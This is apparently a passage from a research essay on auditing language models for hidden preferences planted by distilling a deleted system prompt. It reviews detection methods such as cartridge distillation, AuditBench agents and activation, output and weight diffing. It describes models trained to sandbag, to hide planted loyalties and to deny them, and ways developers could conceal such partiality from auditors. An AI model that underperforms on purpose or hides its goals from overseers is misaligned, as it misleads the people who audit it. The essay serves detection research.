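There are several reasons to doubt this test. The auditor needs the original prompt or something close to it, which would already reveal most of what the test could. In the other six configurations, the prompt either still helped the student or made little difference, so the test could easily miss a distilled model. Wang and colleagues measured correct answers, but the test may not work for preferences, since restoring an instruction to prefer Fanta might well strengthen the preference. They also did not test the starting model with two copies of the prompt, or a model that had learned the same task by ordinary fine-tuning,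 so nobody knows how often the test would flag a model that wasn't distilled.

The remedy is the biggest problem because developers have good reasons to use it even when they have nothing to hide. It makes a product more reliable and often improves accuracy without the prompt too. It also affects the model's internals. In a case study of 16 Sokoban games, activations with and without the prompt had a cosine similarity above about 0.997 in every layer after the remedy, where 1 means they point in the same direction. A strong reaction to a restored prompt therefore justifies investigating a model further, but the absence of one isn't evidence that the model can be trusted.

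### Prompted and trained underperformance

Research on sandbagging compares prompted and trained versions of one behaviour more directly. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) used system prompts to instruct models with 7 to 9 billion weights to do badly on multiple-choice tests. Their scores did not fall below chance, which is where a model should score if it knows the answers and avoids them. Llama instead chose option E 21.1 percentage points more often than it had without the instruction, a shift that anyone comparing the positions of its answers in the two conditions would have noticed.

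If somebody distilled that prompted model, a faithful student would learn to choose option E too. The pattern would show that the model had been instructed to underperform at some stage, but not whether the instruction was still in the context. Consistent with this, Taylor and colleagues found that sandbagging models were easier to detect when they had learned from a model prompted to underperform than when they had learned to imitate a model that really was weaker. Distilling a prompted model copies the signs of deliberate underperformance along with the underperformance itself. The sandbagger that the auditors wanted to deploy had instead learned to match the full probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, so its mistakes looked like that model's honest mistakes.

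*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) applies the same method to models prompted to underperform and models trained to underperform unless they receive a password. The method compares a model's activations during about 40 pairs of honest and sandbagging answers, and uses the difference to restore full performance. In a prompted model, this mostly amounts to switching off an internal signal, while in a password-trained model it means copying in activations recorded with the password present. This may reflect an internal difference between the two kinds of sandbagging, but it could also arise because the two cases used different honest references.

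### What models report about themselves

An assistant that admits to favouring Fanta could be either prompted or distilled. A prompted model can describe its partiality because it can read its instruction, but trained models can sometimes do so as well. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) cites earlier work in which models fine-tuned to behave in a certain way could describe that behaviour, though not reliably, without being trained to describe it. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) produced this ability with a very small change, a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, and a single steering vector recovered the whole effect.

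A denial is no more informative. Lamerton and Roger's models revealed nothing unless the auditor already knew the politician's name, and a prompted model may have instructions to deny everything.

An auditor with the weights can try to make self-reports more reliable. The method in *Introspection Adapters* trains an additional LoRA adapter that makes fine-tuned versions of a model describe what they have learned. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the weights of each such version as

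θ_i = θ₀ + τ_i,

where θ₀ is the starting model and τ_i the change that fine-tuning made. The adapter trains on many versions whose changes the researchers know, then answers questions about a version it has not seen before. This could help to separate the two causes, because a model that owes its partiality to a prompt has a τ of zero. With the prompt deleted, the adapter should find nothing to report, while a distilled model should still describe its preference. But the method can also produce false reports, which is why researchers have added a second round of training to reduce them. The auditor would need to check how often the adapter reports a partiality in an unmodified starting model.

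### What a published prompt can show

When a developer publishes a system prompt that favours nobody, readers can conclude that the model is impartial only if the published text is complete and current, and if partiality could come only from an instruction in the prompt.

Published prompts have not always been complete. In July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic messages, a post-mortem blamed wording that Willison found nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. He attributed such gaps to xAI updating the published prompts manually. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024, but not for its API. Willison noted that the published text left out the descriptions of Claude's tools. In November 2025, the institute credited only Anthropic and xAI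 with publishing prompts, and found no such transparency for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major laboratory to publish the prompts of its chat systems, which conflicts with the institute's account of xAI.

Even a complete prompt can be neutral because its developer is trying to correct a bias in the weights. Grok 4 tended to look up Elon Musk's views, so xAI added a line to its prompt telling the model not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Someone who read only that line, without knowing about the tendency it was meant to suppress, would think Grok unusually independent.

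A distilled model can be partial even when its system prompt is neutral. A developer can distill an instruction to prefer Fanta, delete it from the prompt, and honestly publish a complete, current and neutral prompt, while the model continues to prefer Fanta. Publishing the prompt is still useful because it lets outsiders rule out the prompt as the cause of any partiality and rerun the model with the same text. But the case that the model is impartial can be no stronger than the evidence about its weights.

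Official disclosure rules also focus on the prompt in use. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to include the system prompt and the principles the model is supposed to follow in a Model Report. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets out what federal agencies must ask vendors of language models. One of its principles forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A secretly distilled political preference would clearly violate this principle.

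However, the documents that agencies must request would not reveal the violation. They include usage policies, model cards and user guides, but not the system prompt. An agency that wants more assurance may ask for system prompts, bias evaluations and information about training that affects factual accuracy. The memorandum does not specifically mention the prompts developers use to make training data, and it tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures, and the memorandum will lapse in December 2027 unless the Office of Management and Budget decides otherwise.

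### Generation records

Records of those prompts would best address the worry about distillation. The instruction to prefer Fanta had to be in the teacher's context when the teacher wrote the training answers or scored the student's. If the developer logged every context, an auditor could read the instruction in the logs as easily as in a live system prompt. The logs would be most useful where the training text looks innocent. Lamerton and Roger showed that a language model could pick out planted conversations in a dataset, because those conversations displayed the loyalty openly. Lists of numbers from a teacher prompted to love owls show no visible sign of that preference, but the teacher's logged context would contain the instruction.

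A dishonest developer could replace the incriminating prompt in the log with a neutral one. An auditor might detect this by regenerating a sample of the recorded outputs from the logged weights, prompt and random seed. If the logged prompt is the real one, nearly every token should match, as in the checks *DiFR* describes. If it isn't, some digits in the number lists would differ. For on-policy distillation, the log would also have to include the teacher's probabilities, because the student generates the text, and rerunning it would produce the same numbers whatever prompt the teacher had.

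An auditor who replays a log can't find entries the developer left out. To check for those, the auditor would have to repeat the whole training run and compare the weights, which is expensive and rarely gives an exact match. Some partialities also have no prompt to record, for example when the teacher acquired its preference through earlier fine-tuning. When a company buys conversations from an outside supplier, the prompt that shaped them may exist only in the supplier's records.

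## Finding a partiality whose subject is unknown

An auditor who has no record of the training prompts has to look for a partiality in the model itself. The search is easy for an auditor who already suspects a preference among sodas. Talaei and colleagues' Fanta student named Fanta in half of its answers about favourite sodas, so an auditor who asked five such questions would see the name in at least two answers about 80% of the time. But nothing in the student's answers about gardening or tax law would lead an auditor to ask about sodas.

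The auditor could work through a list of subjects. A program can easily ask five questions about each of 1,000 subjects, but the answers are hard to interpret because models have favourites that nobody planted. Asking the starting model the same questions would let the auditor discount these, but some differences between the two models will arise by chance. If that happens for one subject in twenty, the list will produce about 50 false leads and perhaps one true one. A list of subjects can also miss a partiality that appears only in certain circumstances. One of the behaviours in AuditBench, the collection of test models built by Sheshadri and colleagues, appears only when the user is a researcher at Anthropic.

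### Searching by conversation

AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours. Half learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it and half from documents that describe it. All 56 then had either weaker or stronger training to stop them confessing to it. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, show up in almost any conversation. Another, a preference for Russia's interests, appears in discussions of policy. AuditBench labels this preference "Secret Loyalty", though it is a partiality in the sense used here.

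The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could write system prompts, send messages and hold long conversations with the model being audited. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a judge model counted the run as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 configurations, one with chat alone and 12 with an additional tool, and ran each 16 times on every model.

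| Additional tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated inputs | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated inputs | 53.2% |
| Fixing the start of the answer, with generated inputs | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tool made the suspect continue plain text instead of answering as an assistant. The next best made it write messages as if it were the user, and the agent used this tool to find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. The suspect wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which in effect supplied the missing subject, and the agent then tested how the suspect treated such users. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training against confession. It rarely did so with chat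 alone.

These three techniques helped only when another model generated up to 100 varied inputs at a time. When the agent had to think up the inputs itself, their success rates were about 35%, no better than chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.

Petri is an open-source auditing agent from Anthropic. It turns short descriptions of scenarios into long conversations with the suspect model, and a judge model scores the results for worrying behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it on 106 standard scenarios, many of them about opportunities for sabotage, and gave summaries of the 50 highest-scoring conversations to their own agent. With these summaries, the agent recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it recognised a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60, because it spent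 its effort on ideas taken from the summaries. Some summaries described another planted behaviour, in which the model grew steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, but agents mistook it for flattery.

Five of the tools read or altered the suspect's internal activations. One of them lists concepts that seem to be active inside the model. The agent identified a document-trained model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with that list, and in 1 of 16 without it. Averaged over all behaviours, the five tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession. Success stayed at about 34% on the corresponding conversation-trained models. None of the five tools compared the suspect with its starting model.

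An auditor of a real product would probably do worse than these figures suggest. Every model in the test had a planted behaviour and the agent knew it, so the test did not measure false alarms. Ten guesses is also a generous allowance, and Sheshadri and colleagues had used 12 of the 56 models, including two with the preference for Russia, to develop the tools. However, a more capable agent than Haiku might make better use of the same tools.

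### Why demonstrations hide better than descriptions

The overall success rates combine two ways of planting a behaviour that gave very different results. On document-trained models, text completion with generated inputs succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the weaker training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. On conversation-trained models, its gains were modest and largely disappeared after the stronger training. Conversation-trained models with the stronger training were the hardest group, with an average success rate of 22.2% across tools. In this group, nine of the 12 tools made the agent worse, and none improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

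The most likely explanation is the difference in the models' training text. A document-trained model learned from thousands of texts that describe its behaviour, so it may write another description when it continues a piece of plain text. A conversation-trained model learned only from examples of the behaviour, so it can at most write another example. The auditor then has to recognise the partiality in that example, which is hard because a reply slightly too sympathetic to Russia's position in a trade dispute looks much like any other reply.

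Some of the difference may be a side effect of how researchers usually train on documents. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, planted four of the AuditBench behaviours in Qwen3 14B using the common shortcut of training the finished assistant on documents. The models also became more likely to treat fictional things as real. The average probability they assigned to the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, being real rose from 3% to 53%, and for Harry Potter it rose from 1% to 55%. When Nutter and colleagues instead trained an earlier version of the model, from before it had become an assistant, and added the resulting weight change to the finished one, the probabilities were 18% for the Tyrell Corporation and 25% for Harry Potter. They did not test whether this made the behaviours harder to find. But they cite evidence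 that interpretability methods can detect traces of the shortcut, so the high success rates on document-trained models may partly reflect damage that a more careful method would avoid.

Context distillation normally trains a student on the prompted model's behaviour rather than a description of it, so the conversation-trained models are the better guide to a distilled prompt. The match isn't exact, because the AuditBench conversations came from a different model and were meant to show the behaviour clearly. Prasanna and colleagues' student models did describe hidden behaviours readily, but their teachers had learned from documents. An auditor who can only talk to a distilled model should probably expect a success rate much closer to a third than to 87%.

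### Distilling the difference into a cartridge

The owl and Fanta students were test cases for a method called Distill to Detect, which Talaei and colleagues presented at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling. The method doesn't require a guess about the subject. It does require the starting model and the suspect's output probabilities. It has four steps:

1. The auditor freezes a copy of the starting model and places a small cartridge before its input.
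2. The suspect and the copy both process everyday instructions, 5,000 in the experiments, that have no connection with the hidden preference.
3. Training adjusts the cartridge, and nothing else, to bring the copy's probabilities closer to the suspect's.
4. An automated auditor questions the copy, with the cartridge attached, instead of the suspect.

If p_θ is the suspect, p₀ the starting model and α the cartridge's trained vectors, the loss is

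L(α) = E_x [ KL( p_θ(y|x) ‖ p₀(y|α,x) ) ].

This reverses context distillation, since the auditor turns the weight change that the developer made from a prompt back into something that takes the place of a prompt.

If the copy matched the suspect perfectly, it would be just as hard to audit. The method therefore needs a cartridge that is too small to produce a perfect match. The cartridge has at most a few million trainable numbers, while the model has 3 billion. Talaei and colleagues argue that such a cartridge will reproduce the planted preference but leave out much of the rest, including whatever kept the preference hidden.

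### Why a small cartridge might amplify a preference

Let Δ(y,x) be the amount by which training raised the score of token y after input x, and let φ(y,x) be the amount by which the cartridge raises it. When both are small, the KL divergence is approximately

½ Σ_y p₀(y|x) [Δ(y,x) − φ(y,x)]².

This is a squared error that gives likely tokens more weight. The weights come from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a distribution is to small changes in its scores.

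We can picture Δ as a table with a row for each input and a column for each token. A preference for Fanta raises the values in the same few columns in nearly every row, so a single pattern describes it. The other effects of training differ from row to row, so describing them takes many patterns. A cartridge with room for only a few patterns works best if it holds the ones that reduce the weighted error most. Talaei and colleagues assume the preference is among them.

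Talaei and colleagues prove that discarding other effects of training amplifies the preference only if those effects were, on balance, pushing the preferred word down. Suppose that in answers about gardening, the preference raises the suspect's score for Fanta by 5 while the other effects of training lower it by 3. The score is then only 2 higher than the starting model's, and the suspect almost never mentions the soda. If the cartridge keeps the whole 5 but only 1 of the 3, the copy's score is 4 higher than the starting model's, so the preference shows twice as strongly as in the suspect. With a cartridge large enough to keep everything, the copy's score would be only 2 higher.

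The measurements support part of this account. For the owl student, the eight leading patterns contained 86% of the shift towards owl-related words but only 51% of the total change, so the preference is concentrated, as the argument assumes. But those patterns would amplify the preference only if they contained more than 100% of the shift, and they hold slightly less of it than the suspect does. The measurement therefore doesn't show that the discarded effects were hiding the preference.

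Talaei and colleagues give a further explanation, based on the cartridge's format. Like a stored prompt, a cartridge consists of key and value vectors. A cartridge at least as long as the prompt could therefore hold the prompt's own vectors, and the copy would behave exactly like the prompted model. Since the suspect learned to imitate the prompted model, this cartridge would bring the loss close to zero. Their proposition is that the deleted prompt, in cartridge form, is one solution to the auditor's problem.

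The proposition gives another possible reason for amplification. The Fanta student had only half learned its preference, so a cartridge that recovered the prompt would express the preference more strongly than the student did. For the same reason, the loss would not be exactly zero, and training might not find this solution.

If limited capacity were enough to amplify the preference, a very small LoRA adapter should amplify it too. Talaei and colleagues tried LoRA ranks from 1 to 256 on the Fanta student, and the auditor's success rate stayed between 33% and 47%, compared with 33% for the student itself. They attribute the cartridge's advantage to its format, because the prompt's vectors are a ready-made solution for a cartridge and a LoRA adapter has no equivalent.

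The format doesn't fully explain the results either. The proposition doesn't apply to the 272-token description of an owl, which is 17 times as long as a 16-token cartridge, yet the auditor identified that preference in 29 of 30 sessions with the cartridge. Talaei and colleagues also tried cartridges of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens, and the preference was strongest at 16. The proposition doesn't explain the decline after 16, because a longer cartridge also has room for a ten-word prompt. The capacity argument does predict a decline, as larger cartridges begin to reproduce the effects that hide the preference.

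An auditor won't know the best size in advance. Talaei and colleagues recommend trying all five and taking the strongest result. This takes little compute, but each try could produce a false lead.

### Detection rates

Talaei and colleagues used Petri as the main auditor but replaced its standard scenarios, which are designed to find harmful conduct, not a liking for a soda. They told the auditor that the model had a hidden preference, but not what it concerned. The auditor asked short, unconnected questions and looked for recurring answers. They ran 30 sessions on each model and counted a session as a success only if the auditor named the right animal or brand. The table gives the percentage of successful sessions for the suspect and for copies made with a cartridge, with a LoRA adapter and by training all the weights.

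| Model and preference | Suspect | Cartridge | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, owl | 37 | 70 | 10 | 17 |
| Llama, Fanta | 33 | 100 | 47 | 47 |
| Llama, owl described but not named | 20 | 100 | 27 | 27 |
| Llama, Fanta described but not named | 30 | 100 | 27 | 27 |
| Qwen, owl | 12 | 40 | 7 | 23 |
| Qwen, Fanta | 8 | 47 | 7 | 3 |

With 30 sessions, each rate has a standard error of up to nine points, which is too small to explain the cartridge's lead. The cartridge also raised the AuditBench agent's success rate from 13% to 30% for the owl and from 17% to 67% for Fanta. After further mathematics training, the owl student's partiality was still found in 93% of sessions with the cartridge, compared with about 27% with the other two kinds of copy.

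The Qwen results are much weaker. Even with the cartridge, the auditor missed the preference in more than half of the sessions, although the Qwen students had fairly strong preferences. The cartridge raised their owl preference rate only slightly, from 0.66 to 0.70, and lowered their Fanta rate from 0.82 to 0.72, so on this model it cannot have helped the auditor by strengthening answers on the preference's own topic.

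The same is true of the Llama Fanta student. Asked directly about sodas, the cartridge copy named Fanta 80% of the time and the best LoRA copy 74%, but the auditor identified the preference in every session with the cartridge copy and in fewer than half of those with the LoRA copy. Talaei and colleagues think that the larger adapters also learned in which situations the suspect doesn't mention Fanta. The cartridge copy apparently mentions Fanta when simply asked to name something it likes, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the subject.

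False findings are a serious problem. In about a quarter of sessions, the auditor reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy that nobody had planted. At that rate, an auditor that raised an alarm after any positive session would almost certainly report this bias within 30 sessions. Counting how often each finding recurs is better, but rates of 33% for Fanta and 25% for nuclear energy would not show which bias is real. The cartridge's 100% rate would be high enough to do so. But Talaei and colleagues report no trial on a model that had gone through harmless fine-tuning, so it is unknown how often a cartridge would amplify a harmless quirk into a convincing false lead.

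### Reading the differences directly

An auditor who has both models can also subtract one's activations from the other's without training anything. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the suspect and the starting model on the first few tokens of 10,000 passages of web text and averaged the difference between their activations. They used the model to identify the tokens this average most resembled. They also added the average to the suspect's activations as it generated text, which exaggerated what training had changed.

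One of their test models was a version of Qwen2.5 7B that Cloud and colleagues had given a preference for cats by training it on number sequences. The most prominent words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With the activation difference added, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a line about coffee for cat lovers. An agent built on GPT-5 identified the preference from these results without sending the model any messages of its own. Activations can therefore reveal a preference even when the training data shows no visible sign of it.

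The agent identified the broad subject for 91% of 33 models with various kinds of training when it had these results and could send five messages, and for 39% when it could only chat but had 50 messages. Minder and colleagues warn that such traces are probably overfitting to training data that all has the same theme. They found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, and the traces weakened when the training data also contained unrelated text. Auditors of commercial models will probably succeed less often, because those models are trained on much more varied data.

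The output scores are simpler to compare. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) gave both models ordinary web text and recorded, at each position, the 100 tokens whose scores training had raised most. They then counted which tokens appeared most often in these lists. In the earlier soda example, a rise of 4 in Fanta's score made the word appear in only one unrelated answer in 200. Subtracting the original model's scores from the trained model's would show that rise at every position, whether or not the model wrote the word.

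This method found more relevant words than the activation method at every mixture of narrow and ordinary training data that Kocher and colleagues tried. They also applied it to a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false claims about what reward models, the models that score outputs during training, score highly. That version had then been trained to hide this. A single pass produced words related to at least a third of the claims, including "chocolate", from a claim that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing it. Words for colours, which related to a claim about answers in Spanish, appeared only when the method used Spanish or multilingual text. An auditor who used only English web pages could therefore still miss a partiality tied to a rare situation.

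Some auditors add a multiple of the score difference back while the suspect model writes, to make rare behaviour common. Kocher and colleagues point out that a very unlikely word may need such a large multiple that the text stops making sense. A cartridge might avoid this problem because training fits it to whole distributions. But Talaei and colleagues did not compare it with any of these simpler methods, and nobody has shown that it finds preferences that subtraction would miss.

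Auditors can also subtract the weights. A LoRA adapter of rank 8 changes each matrix along at most eight directions, so there is little to search. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a method that examines such directions flagged 56–100% of prompts containing a backdoor trigger, with a false-alarm rate of 1% or less. However, it can detect only behaviours that occur in the text the auditor runs through the model, so an auditor who doesn't know the subject of a partiality may miss it. The paper also cites a weight-based detector whose score fell from 1.00 (perfect) on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 (chance is 0.5) on models with 7 billion.

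*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) treats comparisons of weights, activations and outputs before and after fine-tuning as forms of one procedure. The procedure extracts a few directions from the difference and turns each into a ranked list of words, which someone still has to interpret. One test case is a negative view of a person, which is closer to political partiality than a liking for owls is. *WaXup* (2026) instead trains a model to describe weight differences in words, using 4,660 examples from models that each acted as a fan of a subject, such as *Star Wars*, when given a trigger. It is unclear how well a model trained on these examples would recognise partiality towards a government.

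Nearly all of these tests use behaviours that researchers planted. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes an exception, political censorship in two Chinese models released by companies. The method ranks prompts by signs of hidden behaviour in the activations. The maximum score is 1, and random ordering scored 0.16. The censorship was much harder to detect than a planted behaviour. Depending on the measure, Qwen2.5 scored 0.30 or 0.54 and DeepSeek 0.21 or 0.22, while a model that researchers had trained to underperform on tests scored 0.87 or 0.94.

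### Faint preferences and open-ended loyalties

Most commercial developers don't release their starting models, so outsiders can seldom use these comparisons. Talaei and colleagues also concede that the cartridge might not capture a very slight preference, but they consider a shift that small unlikely to affect behaviour. That is reasonable for a single user, but across ten million recommendations, raising a brand's share from 20% to 22% gives it 200,000 more recommendations.

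They tested only one-word favourites, and they name political framing as a bias that may not reduce to a few patterns. Loyalty to a senator would be harder still, and the two explanations for the cartridge's success lead to different predictions about it. By the capacity argument, the cartridge may fail, because advice to a journalist and a reminder to a donor have no words in common. The loyalty would be spread over many patterns, and a small cartridge might discard most of them. By the format argument, it may succeed, because the instruction to advance the senator's interests is a single line, and its key and value vectors fit into a short cartridge however many different acts result.

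The second prediction depends on the student having learned the goal. If it learned only a collection of habits, the prompt's vectors would no longer reproduce its behaviour. The everyday instructions used to train the cartridge would also have to include enough cases that affect the senator's interests, and an auditor who doesn't know about the senator cannot deliberately include them.

Even if the cartridge recovered the loyalty, the auditor might not recognise it. The auditors in these experiments succeeded by noticing the same answer recurring. A copy loyal to the senator would give a different answer each time, so the auditor would have to notice that a delayed news story and a well-timed appeal for money both help the same person.
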